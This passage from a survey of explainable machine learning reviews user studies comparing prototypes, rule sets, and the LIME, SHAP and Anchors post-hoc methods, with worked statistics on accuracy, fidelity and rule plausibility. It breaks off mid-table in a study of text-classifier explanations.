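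Participants assigned 85.9% of the recipes correctly with prototypes (165 of 192) and 71.3% with topics (137 of 192). Guessing would have given at most 25%. They took about 32 seconds per question with either method. Kim and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 12.15 for the difference in accuracy, which matches a calculation that treats all 384 answers as independent. Each person gave 16 answers, so the true uncertainty could differ from what that test implies.

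The cause of the improvement is less clear. Participants never saw the defining features, so the experiment tested only the prototype half of the explanation. A real recipe contains ingredients that people cook together, whereas a list of probable ingredients can mix items from several dishes. The advantage may come from showing a real example, regardless of how it was chosen.

One referee suggested a way to check this in the reviews of *The Bayesian Case Model*, which the machine-learning conference NIPS has published. The study could have shown participants the real recipe that best fits each topic, so that they compared one real recipe with another. The referee also worried that participants might have seen the prototype's name, which would have revealed the answer. The researchers replied that they had hidden the names. However, they had told participants that they were looking at an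 "example recipe" in one condition and "typical ingredients" in the other, so the wording differed as well as the content.

The first author and an independent analyst sorted the recipes by hand, and their labels were identical to both models' predictions. The same answer was therefore correct whether the key was the model's behaviour or the kind of dish. Someone who recognised a chilli from its ingredients could match it to the group that looked like chilli without learning anything about how the model sorts recipes. The study shows that prototypes helped people identify the groups, but it can't show whether people could have predicted the model's answer for a recipe that it had put in the wrong group.

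Participants reported no significant preference for either method, and Kim and colleagues infer that participants did not realize they had performed better with prototypes. With 24 people, the questionnaire could easily have missed a modest preference. Still, the questionnaire alone would have given researchers no evidence that prototypes worked better.

*Confusions over Time*, by Lakkaraju and Leskovec, presents a later model that uses the same kind of explanation, but the paper includes no comparable test of whether other people understand it. The model groups decision makers, such as judges and doctors, by the errors they make, and describes each group by a prototype and its most important features. One result was that doctors in their first year of practice tended to recommend strong asthma treatments to patients who would have improved on milder ones. The researchers evaluated interpretability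 by inspecting such results themselves and by calculating how accurately the descriptions fitted the groups. If a group is described as "female", for example, its purity is the share of its members who are women, and its inverse purity is the share of all the women who are in the group. Purity averaged between 81% and 84% on three data sets.

### When rules imitate a neural network

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, used rules as surrogates for a separate classifier, whereas in all the rule studies so far the rules were the classifier. They trained a five-layer neural network to predict depression from medical records, then had several rule learners imitate its outputs. Their own method, MUSE, produces a two-level rule set. An outer condition picks out a group of patients, such as those who smoke and don't exercise, and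 the rules inside it describe what the network predicts for that group.

The researchers randomly assigned each of 33 participants an explanation from MUSE, the 2016 rule-set method or the Bayesian list method, and asked each person five questions. One question was whether the explanation made it certain that a 65-year-old woman was healthy. Participants who answered no had to say what else would need to be true.

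| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| 2016 rule-set method | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian rule list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

Sets again beat the list, though by less than in 2016. About 11 people saw each explanation, so each percentage is based on roughly 55 answers. MUSE's lead is about three answers over the older rule-set method and about six over the list. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on its lead over the list would be about 12 points, slightly more than the lead itself. The differences in time are larger, but Lakkaraju and colleagues report no margins of error for them.

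MUSE also lets users choose the features for the outer conditions. Another 11 participants used a version that the researchers had arranged around the features in each question. They got 98.3% right and took 78 seconds per question, about half as long as participants with the standard version. They had less to search through because the group in the question already had its own heading.

The researchers had planned to test LIME the same way. However, LIME fits a separate simple model around each case without stating which other cases that model covers. Early discussions with a few people suggested that the questions would be almost impossible to answer from its output. They instead showed 12 people explanations from both methods and asked which they would rather use for such questions, and all 12 chose MUSE.

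All 12 participants preferred MUSE, but some people in the wider population may not. If a share p of people prefer MUSE, the chance that 12 random people all do so is p¹², which falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.74. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 74% to 100%. The survey's main weakness is that it asked participants to choose a tool for questions about whole groups of patients, while LIME explains individual outputs. LIME's own user studies gave people different tasks. The 12 participants said which explanation they would rather work from, and their answers contain no information about which one was more faithful to the network.

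### How well would these readers predict the network?

The percentages in the MUSE study have a similar limit, because Lakkaraju and colleagues scored answers against the explanation's text rather than the network's outputs.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Write r for the share of cases in which people read the surrogate correctly, and f for its fidelity. With two classes, two mistakes cancel out, as they did for participants who gave their own opinion instead of predicting the classifier. If the reader's errors are independent of the surrogate's:

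Agreement with the classifier = rf + (1 − r)(1 − f)

With r at 0.945 and f at 0.8, this gives 0.756 + 0.011, or about 77%. A fidelity of 80% is realistic for MUSE, which reached about that level with ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20. The researchers do not give the fidelity of the explanations that participants saw, so the 77% is only an illustration. The same calculation for all three reading scores looks like this:

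| Read correctly | Agreement at 80% fidelity | Agreement at 90% fidelity | Agreement at 100% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.5% (MUSE) | 77% | 86% | 94.5% |
| 89.2% (2016 rule-set method) | 74% | 81% | 89.2% |
| 83.7% (Bayesian rule list) | 70% | 77% | 83.7% |

Lower fidelity also reduces the benefit of readability. The formula can be rearranged as (1 − f) + r(2f − 1), so at 80% fidelity each point of reading accuracy adds only 0.6 points of agreement, and at 50% fidelity it adds nothing. A list that people read correctly 83.7% of the time would produce the same agreement at 90% fidelity as MUSE would at 80%. A study that scores only reading accuracy would rank MUSE first despite this tie.

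People's errors in reading the surrogate may not be independent of the surrogate's own errors. Agreement would rise to 85.5% if people misread the surrogate only where it was wrong about the network, and fall to 74.5% if they misread it only where it was right. Unusual patients might be hard for both the reader and the surrogate, which would raise agreement. Researchers would need a simulatability test to measure the actual agreement.

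### When the rules are the model

If the rule set is itself the classifier, f equals 1 and agreement equals r. A student who applied the 2016 rules correctly was therefore predicting the classifier's output. MUSE's rules imitate a separate classifier, so a participant who applied them correctly was predicting the output of the imitation.

This holds only if the displayed rules alone determine the output. The 2016 rule sets needed a tie-break or a default class in 14% to 22% of cases. In the paper's example set, a smoker of 55 with a respiratory illness satisfies a rule for lung cancer, but a rule for depression also applies if the same patient is at risk of depression and has had it before. Lakkaraju and colleagues broke such ties in favour of the rule that had performed better on the training data, but a reader can't tell from the rules which one that was. Strictly, nobody could be "absolutely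 sure" that a smoker of 55 with a respiratory illness belonged to the lung cancer class without first checking that no conflicting rule applied.

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, argue that such conflicts undermine the reasons people take from a rule set, even when the output is clear. In the original loan set, one rule approves anyone with an income of at least £30,000 and another refuses anyone with missed payments. If refusal takes priority when both apply, an applicant with an income of £50,000 and no missed payments gets her loan, and the income rule seems to explain why. But her income did not guarantee approval, because she would have been refused if she had missed a payment. Her clean payment record is therefore part of the reason, although the rule that approved her does not include it.

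They call it negative overlap when two rules with different outputs can apply to the same input. They prove that if a rule's conditions fix features at particular values and no conflicting rule can overlap with it, those features are enough to guarantee the output. For the features to be a minimal reason, with nothing superfluous, the rule set must also have no redundant conditions.

A condition in a rule can be redundant because it follows from the rule's other conditions. In one of the researchers' examples, a rule requires that a person has a salary and is older than ten, but only adults have salaries, so the age condition excludes nobody. A condition can also be redundant because of another rule. The same rule requires that the person's size is not 140, but a second rule gives the same output to everyone who has a salary and a size of 140. Size therefore makes no difference among people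 who meet the first rule's other conditions, although a reader who sees only that rule would think it does.

Siala and colleagues then checked how common these faults are in models from widely used software. In rule sets from Orange, about half of all pairs of rules with different outputs could conflict on some possible input. For Boomer, the figure was 99%, which is less surprising because Boomer deliberately combines the votes of many overlapping rules. Decision trees avoid conflicts because each input follows only one path, but they often contain redundant conditions. In 175 classification trees from the software library scikit-learn, an average of 33% of the conditions were unnecessary because of other branches.

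The overlap figures count possible conflicts between rules. They do not show that half of all real cases are in dispute, because two rules may conflict only on a combination of features that hardly anyone has. The researchers also did not test the 2016 method, which penalises overlap when it learns. They left out rule lists because they consider them intrinsically difficult to explain, so their criticism of rule sets does not support returning to lists.

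Their work is a logical analysis without participants, so it doesn't measure how often people draw the wrong conclusion. But it identifies mistakes that the usual questions would miss. Someone who applies the rule about salary and size exactly as written will get every output right, so a prediction test would record perfect understanding. The same person might well answer incorrectly that changing the size to 140 would alter the output.

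## What makes rules easy to use, and what makes them convincing?

When one whole method beats another, as rule sets beat Bayesian lists, it is hard to tell which of the winner's properties helped. Researchers at Harvard and Google therefore wrote rule sets by hand and changed one property at a time. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported six experiments, and *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reported six more from largely the same team. Both papers used the invented aliens described earlier and scored answers against the displayed rules.

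### Lines, concepts and repeated terms

In the 2018 experiments, participants only checked whether a recommended food or medicine fitted an alien's rules. In the 2019 experiments, participants also predicted recommendations and judged whether changing one fact would matter. Each experiment varied one of three kinds of complexity.

To vary length, the researchers used between two and ten lines, and either two or five terms in the "then" part of a rule, such as "vegetables and candy or spices". To test new concepts, they either added lines that defined a term for later rules to use or wrote out the conditions wherever they were needed. For example, a lender could define a "steady applicant" as someone with no missed payments and at least five years in the job, and then write rules about steady applicants. To vary repetition, the researchers changed how many times the facts in the question appeared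 in the rules.

The researchers recruited 600 people in 2018 and 900 in 2019 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded those who failed the practice questions and a few who took too long over one question, which left 452 people from 2018 and 367 from 2019. The results therefore describe people who could already follow logical rules. The table shows how each change affected the time people took to answer correctly, first for recipes and then for medicines.

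| Change to the rule set | Narayanan and colleagues, seconds | Lage and colleagues, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8, +3.3 | +1.0, +1.2 |
| One more term in the "then" part | +1.3, +1.7 | +1.6, +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4, +4.6 | +5.9, +6.0 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3, −11.8 | −7.9, −13.0 |
| One more repetition | +2.4, +2.1 | +0.9, +1.9 |

Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts add the most time, followed by length, and that repetition adds much less. Over the range they tested, going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, and going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The difference is less clear in the 2018 figures, where eight extra lines added 26 to 30 seconds and four extra concepts added 18 to 34.

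The comparison is also uneven because participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer, but could skim past a line that was irrelevant to the question. This may explain part of the difference.

Named concepts slowed readers down in both studies, though both teams had expected them to save time. Someone who reads "steady applicant" has to find the definition and then return to the rule, whereas a longer rule with the conditions written out can be checked in one place. In the 2019 study, each named concept appeared only twice, so naming it saved little repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether names help when the concept is familiar or appears more often.

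Repetition had no statistically clear effect on how long readers took in the 2019 study, so Lage and colleagues suggest that designers pay more attention to length and new concepts than to the overlap between rules that the 2016 rule-set method penalises. But Siala and colleagues showed that overlapping rules can contradict each other, which is a reason to avoid overlap even if it slows readers only a little.

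### Satisfaction follows time more than accuracy

None of these properties had a clear effect on accuracy in the 2019 study. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably took longer on harder rules rather than making more mistakes.

Accuracy did change in the 2018 study. Narayanan and colleagues describe their accuracy analysis as a logistic regression, but the reported p-values are possible only if the weights are changes in the share of correct answers. On that reading, each extra line lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for recipes and 1.7 for medicines, so going from two lines to ten would lower it by 9 and 14 points. But each new concept raised accuracy by 2.2 points for recipes and 4.3 for medicines. Only the results for medicines remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

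Participants also rated each explanation from one to ten. Extra lines lowered both ratings and accuracy. In the recipe experiment, each new concept lowered the rating by 0.2 points, although people answered at least as accurately. Their satisfaction was related to how long they took rather than how often they were right. Narayanan and colleagues take one possible reason from psychology, which is that a harder task can push people to think more slowly and carefully.

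The 2019 difficulty ratings, on a five-point scale, also mostly followed response time. People rated rule sets with ten lines about 0.4 points harder than those with two. The type of question mattered more. In the experiments on length, people rated questions about a changed fact a full point harder than predictions, and their odds of answering correctly were about 76% lower for medicines and 82% lower for recipes. For someone who gets 90% of predictions right, that would mean getting about 69% and 62% of the changed-fact questions right. A person who rates a rule set as easy after looking up a few answers may therefore still struggle to work out what would change those answers.

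Participants in the 2019 study also had a financial reason to like quick questions, because they received a fixed $3 and so earned more per minute when they finished sooner. Lage and colleagues ask whether people would still prefer the same rule sets if they had no task to do.

### The same rules in columns

People can also read the same rules at very different speeds depending on the layout. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, recruited 338 people and analysed the answers of 303. Every participant saw the same 18 rules about eight features. One group saw them as ordinary lines of text. The other three saw the features lined up in columns, with the values shown as text, as coloured graphics or as both.

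The rules came from diabetes data. In a pilot, people had predicted the answers by intuition and paid little attention to the display, so the researchers replaced features such as age and body mass index with mineral names. Some questions were about the outcome for given conditions, such as the most common prediction for people with high calcium, and others were about the conditions for a given outcome, such as the most common magnesium level among the rules that predict high risk.

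People took about 40 seconds per question with ordinary text. Columns saved 18 to 19 seconds on questions about outcomes and 7 to 11 seconds on questions about conditions. Most of the time saved came from the columns, though graphics saved up to four more seconds on questions about conditions. Accuracy differed by at most three percentage points. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021), a longer account of the work, explains that readers of a text list must read each symbol to find a value, while position and colour can make matches easier to spot.

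Participants' ratings of confidence and effort barely reflected the time saved, so a researcher relying on them would have missed most of it. Average confidence rose by no more than a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and for one layout it fell slightly on questions about conditions. Reported effort differed by less than 0.3 points. Each participant saw only one layout and so could not compare it with a slower or faster one.

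### Which of two rules is more plausible?

The experiments with aliens and minerals removed anything that might make a rule sound right or wrong. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) used rules about real subjects and didn't ask participants to apply them. They asked people which of two rules was more plausible, and told them they didn't need to check whether either was correct.

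The researchers used computer-learned rules about traffic accidents, the quality of living in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. They selected 158 pairs, each with a shorter and a longer rule that applied to a similar number of cases. In most pairs the two rules also predicted about equally well. Wider coverage alone therefore couldn't explain a preference for the longer rule, and in most pairs neither could better predictions.

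Participants answered on a five-step scale from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. To catch careless answers, the researchers included pairs of rules that differed only in the order of their conditions, so an attentive reader should have no preference. People had to answer at least 70% of these test questions correctly before they could start. Across five experiments, 390 people gave 2,958 usable judgments.

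Participants showed no preference for shorter rules. In two of the four subject areas they preferred longer ones, though Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the preference as weak. The evidence is also less precise than it would be if all the judgments were independent. The analysis treated every judgment as a separate data point, but participants gave between seven and eight each on average, and one person's answers tend to be similar. Only ten of the pairs were about mushrooms, so any result for that subject depends heavily on which ten the researchers chose.

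Much of the apparent disagreement in earlier research on model size comes from differences in what people were asked to do. Huysmans and colleagues had people use a model to answer questions that had correct answers, and found that larger models led to more mistakes, slower answers and lower confidence. Allahyari and Lavesson, whose study Fürnkranz and colleagues cite for the opposite conclusion, asked 100 students for their opinion on which of two models was more understandable.

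A rule's content can matter more than its length. In an earlier experiment by Paulheim, people gave high ratings to the rule that cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics have a high quality of living. They gave low ratings to a rule that predicted the same thing from the number of records made in the city and the number of companies there. The second rule is also easy to apply but, unlike the Olympic rule, doesn't sound like a reason why a city would have a high quality of living.

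Fürnkranz and colleagues cite work by Pazzani and colleagues in which experts were more willing to accept rules whose conditions counted for or against an outcome as they expected. For example, a loan officer would probably object to "if income is at least £30,000 and there are missed payments, approve", even if it fitted the records, because missed payments should count against an applicant.

### Why might extra conditions persuade?

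In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) describe twenty psychological effects that could distort how people read rules. They take the evidence from general psychology and call for experiments on machine-learned rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues use several of these effects to interpret their results.

One is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Compare two rules:

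- If a city is a European capital, its quality of living is high.
- If a city is a European capital and has hosted the Olympics, its quality of living is high.

Write A for being a European capital, B for having hosted the Olympics and C for having a high quality of living. A city that satisfies A, B and C also satisfies A and C, so:

P(A and B and C) ≤ P(A and C)

The longer rule can't correctly classify more cities than the shorter one, but it can be more reliable, because P(C given A and B) may be higher than P(C given A). Preferring the longer rule is therefore not necessarily a mistake. In the crowd experiments, though, the longer rule was usually no more reliable.

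People may also judge a rule by how closely it resembles their idea of the thing it describes. Psychologists call this the representativeness heuristic. For example, the rule "If an animal has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to identify elephants. A rule that adds great weight, grey skin, tusks and big ears identifies them no better, but it is much closer to people's idea of an elephant.

The recognition heuristic is a tendency to favour what one has heard of. One of the experiment's rules about quality of living used the phrase "imperial free city", which few people could explain. A reader might trust the rule about the Olympics more simply because most people know what the Olympics are. To study this, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared people's preferences with each condition's PageRank, a score based on how heavily other entries link to it.

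Extra conditions can also make a rule less convincing. A weak argument for a conclusion can make people believe it less, which is called the weak evidence effect. "If income is at least £30,000 and the applicant owns a diary, approve" may be less convincing than a rule with only the income condition, even if diary owners repay slightly more often. Fürnkranz and colleagues likewise report that the relevance of a rule's conditions did not always affect preferences as expected.

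People may also pay too little attention to the number of cases behind a rule. Kliegr and colleagues give an example with two rules about films:

| If a film came out in 2006 and... | Confidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| ...is in English, its rating is good | 80% | 10% |
| ...John Smith directed it, its rating is good | 90% | 1% |

A rule's confidence is the share of the films it matches that it classifies correctly. Its support is the share of all films that it both matches and classifies correctly. If the data contained 1,800 films, the English rule would correctly classify 180 of the 225 films it matches, and the John Smith rule 18 of 20. The 95% confidence intervals would run from about 74% to 85% for the English rule and from about 70% to 97% for the John Smith rule, so the John Smith rule may be no more accurate. Psychologists have found that people make fewer errors with counts than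 with percentages, so Kliegr and colleagues suggest displaying counts.

### Are the easiest rules also the most convincing?

The format people use most accurately is sometimes also the one they prefer. Narayanan and colleagues report that Huysmans and colleagues found this for decision tables in a credit-scoring task. But the experiments on rule length suggest that rules that are easier to use are not always more plausible. Extra lines slowed people down and lowered their ratings, while people who judged plausibility showed no preference for shorter rules and sometimes preferred longer ones.

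This comparison is indirect. The Harvard team mainly changed the number of rules and the length of their "then" parts, while Fürnkranz and colleagues compared single rules with different numbers of conditions. The Harvard participants rated ease of use, and the Fürnkranz participants rated plausibility. A direct test would give two groups the same pairs of rules, then have one group apply them to new cases and the other judge which rule in each pair is more plausible. Kliegr and colleagues note that people can find a rule plausible without understanding it correctly.

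A designer can choose between very different rules for the same data. Fürnkranz and colleagues present two rule lists that a computer learned from one set of 8,124 mushrooms. One has 11 rules with 13 conditions in total, and its first rule is that a mushroom with a foul smell is poisonous. The other has 7 rules with 35 conditions in total, and its first rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The researchers find the longer rules more convincing, although the shorter ones may be easier to follow.

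Adding up the cases each rule covers shows that both lists identify all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in the data with no false alarms, so they agree on all 8,124 mushrooms. If the classifier were the short list and a designer displayed the long one as its explanation, fidelity on these mushrooms would be 100%. Readers might well prefer it, even though the classifier never uses the veil, gill spacing, bruises or number of rings.

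## How do post-hoc explanation methods compare when people test them?

LIME, SHAP and Anchors are popular post-hoc methods that each explain one classifier output at a time. Their explanations of the same output can differ without any being wrong, because each method describes a different aspect of the model's behavior. The original user studies also tested the methods in different ways, so comparing their results can't show which method is best.

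### Three explanations of one output

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) illustrates the difference with a tiny model that gives a patient a sickness score based on two symptoms.

| Symptoms | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Fever only | 5 |
| Cough only | 5 |
| Both | 2 |

Suppose a patient has both symptoms and scores 2. How much did the fever contribute?

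Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum around one input. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing some of the parts at random.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Find the weights for the parts that best reproduce the classifier's outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily and keeping only a few parts.

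If x is the original input, z an altered copy, f the classifier and g the weighted sum, LIME looks for the g that makes this total small:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. The choice of σ can change the sign of a weight. For the patient with both symptoms, the four rows of the table are the only possible copies. If LIME counts them equally, fever gets a weight of +1. If σ is so small that the row with neither symptom hardly counts, fever gets a weight of about −3, because removing fever raises the score from 2 to 5.

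SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Starting from a patient with no symptoms, fever adds 5 points if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes after the cough. The average is +1. Cough also gets +1, and the two scores add up to the patient's 2. In general, feature i gets the score:

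φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

M is the number of features. The sum runs over every group, or coalition, S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up a score for each feature, only this one meets three conditions: the scores sum to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

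The number of coalitions doubles with each feature and exceeds a million at 20 features, so SHAP software usually estimates the scores. It also has to fill in values for the features that a coalition leaves out, and it often treats features as independent when it does. For the lender's applicants, that would mean pairing southern addresses with northern incomes. One version, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a different rule for weighting the altered copies.

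*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), a later paper by the researchers who developed LIME, proposes a method that gives a rule instead of weights. An anchor is a rule that almost always keeps the output the same, whatever the rest of the input. The program starts with an empty rule and adds conditions. It tests each candidate on altered inputs that satisfy the rule, and accepts it once the tests show with high confidence that the model gives the original output at least 95% of the time. Among the accepted rules, it chooses the one that covers the most inputs. For the sick patient, the anchor needs both symptoms, because with "fever" alone the score could be 5 or 2. For the lender's network, "if the applicant lives in the southern district, refuse" is a perfect anchor that covers half of the 100 applicants.

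### Can people pick the better classifier?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with two classifiers trained on newsgroup posts to sort texts into Christianity and atheism. One relied heavily on accidental clues. The word "Posting", for instance, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. That classifier scored 94.0% on other posts from the same newsgroups but only 57.3% on a new set of religious and atheist websites. The researchers had removed many of the accidental clues by hand for the second classifier, which scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. Anyone who chose by the usual test score, accuracy on the posts, would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the websites.

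Workers on Mechanical Turk saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each explanation had at most six words, and workers saw at most six documents. The explanations came from either LIME or a "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words until the output changes. The documents were either random or selected by a program to cover a variety of important words, and each of the four settings had 100 people. Workers chose well with both methods, but did better with LIME. They also did better with the selected documents than with random ones.

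The correct choice was the classifier that did better on a real task, classifying the websites. But all the workers judged the same pair of classifiers, and they could choose correctly by picking the one whose highlighted words had more to do with religion, because that classifier was also the better one. This strategy would have worked just as well with an unfaithful method that attached sensible words to the better classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues checked faithfulness separately, without participants, on simple classifiers whose important features they knew, and LIME found more than 90% of those features.

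In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. They then showed the students the same ten predictions with LIME's explanations.

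| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This result comes closer to measuring whether people understood the model, because the researchers knew the model relied on snow. But no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking again.

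### Does SHAP divide credit as people would?

Lundberg and Lee asked people to explain simple models and compared their answers with SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks that compares each input with a reference value. Thirty people divided a model's sickness score between fever and cough. Another 52 divided money among three men who were paid according to the best score any of them achieved in a quiz. The men got five, four and no questions right, so they earned $5. SHAP gives them $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee found that SHAP matched the most common human answer in each case much more closely than the other methods did.

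In this test, Lundberg and Lee scored the methods against people's own explanations, whereas most of the studies so far scored people against an answer key. They explicitly assume that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. That is reasonable here because the participants knew exactly how the model worked. With a real black box, participants wouldn't know this, and their answers would instead reflect what they believe about sickness or credit.

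Even with a model that people understand, the test favours one notion of a good explanation. A story about sharing earnings encourages people to think about fair division, the problem SHAP's mathematics came from. The man with four correct answers gets $2, although the group would have earned just as much without him. The gap between credit and the effect of removal is wider for the sickness score. A doctor who sees that fever contributed +1 might expect the score to fall when the fever goes, but it would rise from 2 to 5. LIME's −3 would have predicted that change correctly, but it would have been a poor match for the answers of anyone who split the credit evenly.

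A follow-up to the SHAP work, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), repeated the test on four simple models with 33 people. The methods based on Shapley values, the game-theory term for these scores, matched the human consensus in all twelve cases. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) measured both how well SHAP's scores agreed with people's own and how well people handled alerts with and without SHAP. It found no significant effect on their performance, and no sign that SHAP helped more where it agreed with intuition. However, the estimated effect on performance was imprecise. Converted to odds, it was compatible with SHAP either halving people's odds of success or more than doubling them.

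### Can people predict the model?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors by asking 26 students to predict what models would do, so a prediction was correct if it matched the model's output. In one task the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and in another whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. The students looked at ten outputs and made predictions for ten new cases. They made predictions again after seeing one explanation and then after seeing two. Each student used Anchors for one of the two tasks and LIME for the other. In two further tasks, they predicted how a model would answer questions about a picture.

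The researchers told students to predict only when they were very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. They measured accuracy only on the questions students answered, and called it precision. The last two columns below show the approximate share of all questions that students got right, calculated by multiplying the two reported figures.

| Task and number of explanations | Answered: LIME / Anchors | Right when they answered: LIME / Anchors | Right out of all questions: LIME | Anchors |
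|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 89% / 43% | 68% / 100% | 61% | 43% |
| Income, two | 79% / 62% | 90% / 87% | 71% | 54% |
| Re-arrest, one | 55% / 25% | 98% / 98% | 54% | 24% |
| Re-arrest, two | 63% / 45% | 73% / 96% | 46% | 43% |
| First picture | 72% / 32% | 58% / 93% | 41% | 30% |
| Second picture | 54% / 27% | 76% / 99% | 41% | 27% |

Students' precision was usually higher with Anchors than with LIME, and they were faster with Anchors in every row, taking 4 to 19 seconds per prediction compared with 9 to 38. But they got more predictions right with LIME in every row. Which method is better depends on how much a wrong prediction matters. If a right prediction scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0, each method scores higher in three of the six rows.

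Ribeiro and colleagues argue for precision because people hardly understand a model if they are often confidently wrong about it. That is a good argument where errors have serious consequences. Still, the measure suits their own method, whose rules specify when they apply and are designed for 95% precision. The sample is also small. If half the students used each method, the 98% for Anchors on re-arrest after one explanation comes from about 32 answers.

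In a study of 26 students, 21 preferred Anchors to LIME, and 24 thought they would be more precise with Anchors. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were not. All 12 people in the MUSE survey also chose rules over LIME.

The advantage of Anchors shrinks when an input is close to the model's decision boundary, where small changes reverse the output. For one man whom the income model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race, education and occupation, so it applies to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) compared LIME with SHAP in a user study and found that people understood SHAP's explanations significantly less well for cases near the boundary. Participants became better at predicting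 the model when the researchers also explained some of its mistakes and some counterfactual cases, especially with LIME. So a comparison between LIME and SHAP can depend on which inputs the researchers choose to explain.

### Preferences for images, text, sound and heartbeats

The broadest early comparison, *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020), recorded only preferences. It collected 4,970 choices from 455 Mechanical Turk workers. For each choice, a worker saw an input, a neural network's output and two explanations, and picked the better explanation. The inputs were small photographs, tweets, recordings of single spoken words and electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of a heartbeat).

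The study compared LIME, SHAP, Anchors, two kinds of heat-map, and explanation by example, which shows the training inputs that most resemble the new one. The researchers measured resemblance by the activity in one of the network's last layers, so explanation by example uses information from inside the model.

| Input | Most preferred method | Share of choices when it was available |
|---|---|---|
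| Photographs | Examples | 89.6% |
| Spoken words | Examples | 70.9% |
| Heartbeats | Examples | 84.8% |
| Tweets | LIME | 70.4% |

Jeyakumar and colleagues did not test every method on every type of data. They left LIME and Anchors out of the sound and ECG tests because adapting them was difficult, so the study did not compare LIME with example-based explanations on ECGs. They also left both kinds of heat map out of the text test.

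Examples might lose on text because their relevance is harder to see. Three photographs of ships look like a convincing reason to label another photograph as a ship. In the paper's illustration for text, the network labelled a tweet about cooking with a stepfather as positive, and the supporting examples were about jogging, shopping and a glee club party, topics with little visible connection to the tweet. The anchor for the same tweet was the single word "with". That word may be exactly what drove the network, but few people would call it a good reason for a tweet to be positive.

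In NeurIPS's published reviews of *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), one reviewer raised a related problem with using photographs as explanations. Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes by the sky behind them. Participants will tend to prefer three photographs of aeroplanes in the sky to a heat-map that highlights the sky, because the heat-map looks wrong to them, even though it is the one that shows what the network relied on. The reviewer concluded that the study measures which explanations people agree with most.

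A second reviewer asked what "better" meant in the question, and others doubted that an average person could judge explanations of an ECG. For ECGs, the researchers even gave participants the true diagnosis as part of an attention check. Different colours or resolution for the heat-maps might also have changed the result. One reviewer still thought the study worth having as a complement to automatic measures. Another recommended asking people to guess the network's output and comparing them with a group that saw no explanations.

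### Guessing what a text classifier will do

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018), crowdworkers read a film review or a newsgroup post with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed how a neural network had classified it. Nguyen included many texts that the network had misclassified and told the workers this, so that they couldn't rely on giving the true label.

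Besides LIME, the study tested two simpler methods. Omission deletes one word at a time and records how much the network's confidence drops. The gradient method calculates how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each word's value. Nguyen ran LIME twice, once with 500 altered copies of each text and once with 5,000.

| Highlighted words chosen by | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroup posts |
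|---|---|---|
| Chance | 52% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 80% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85% | 76% |
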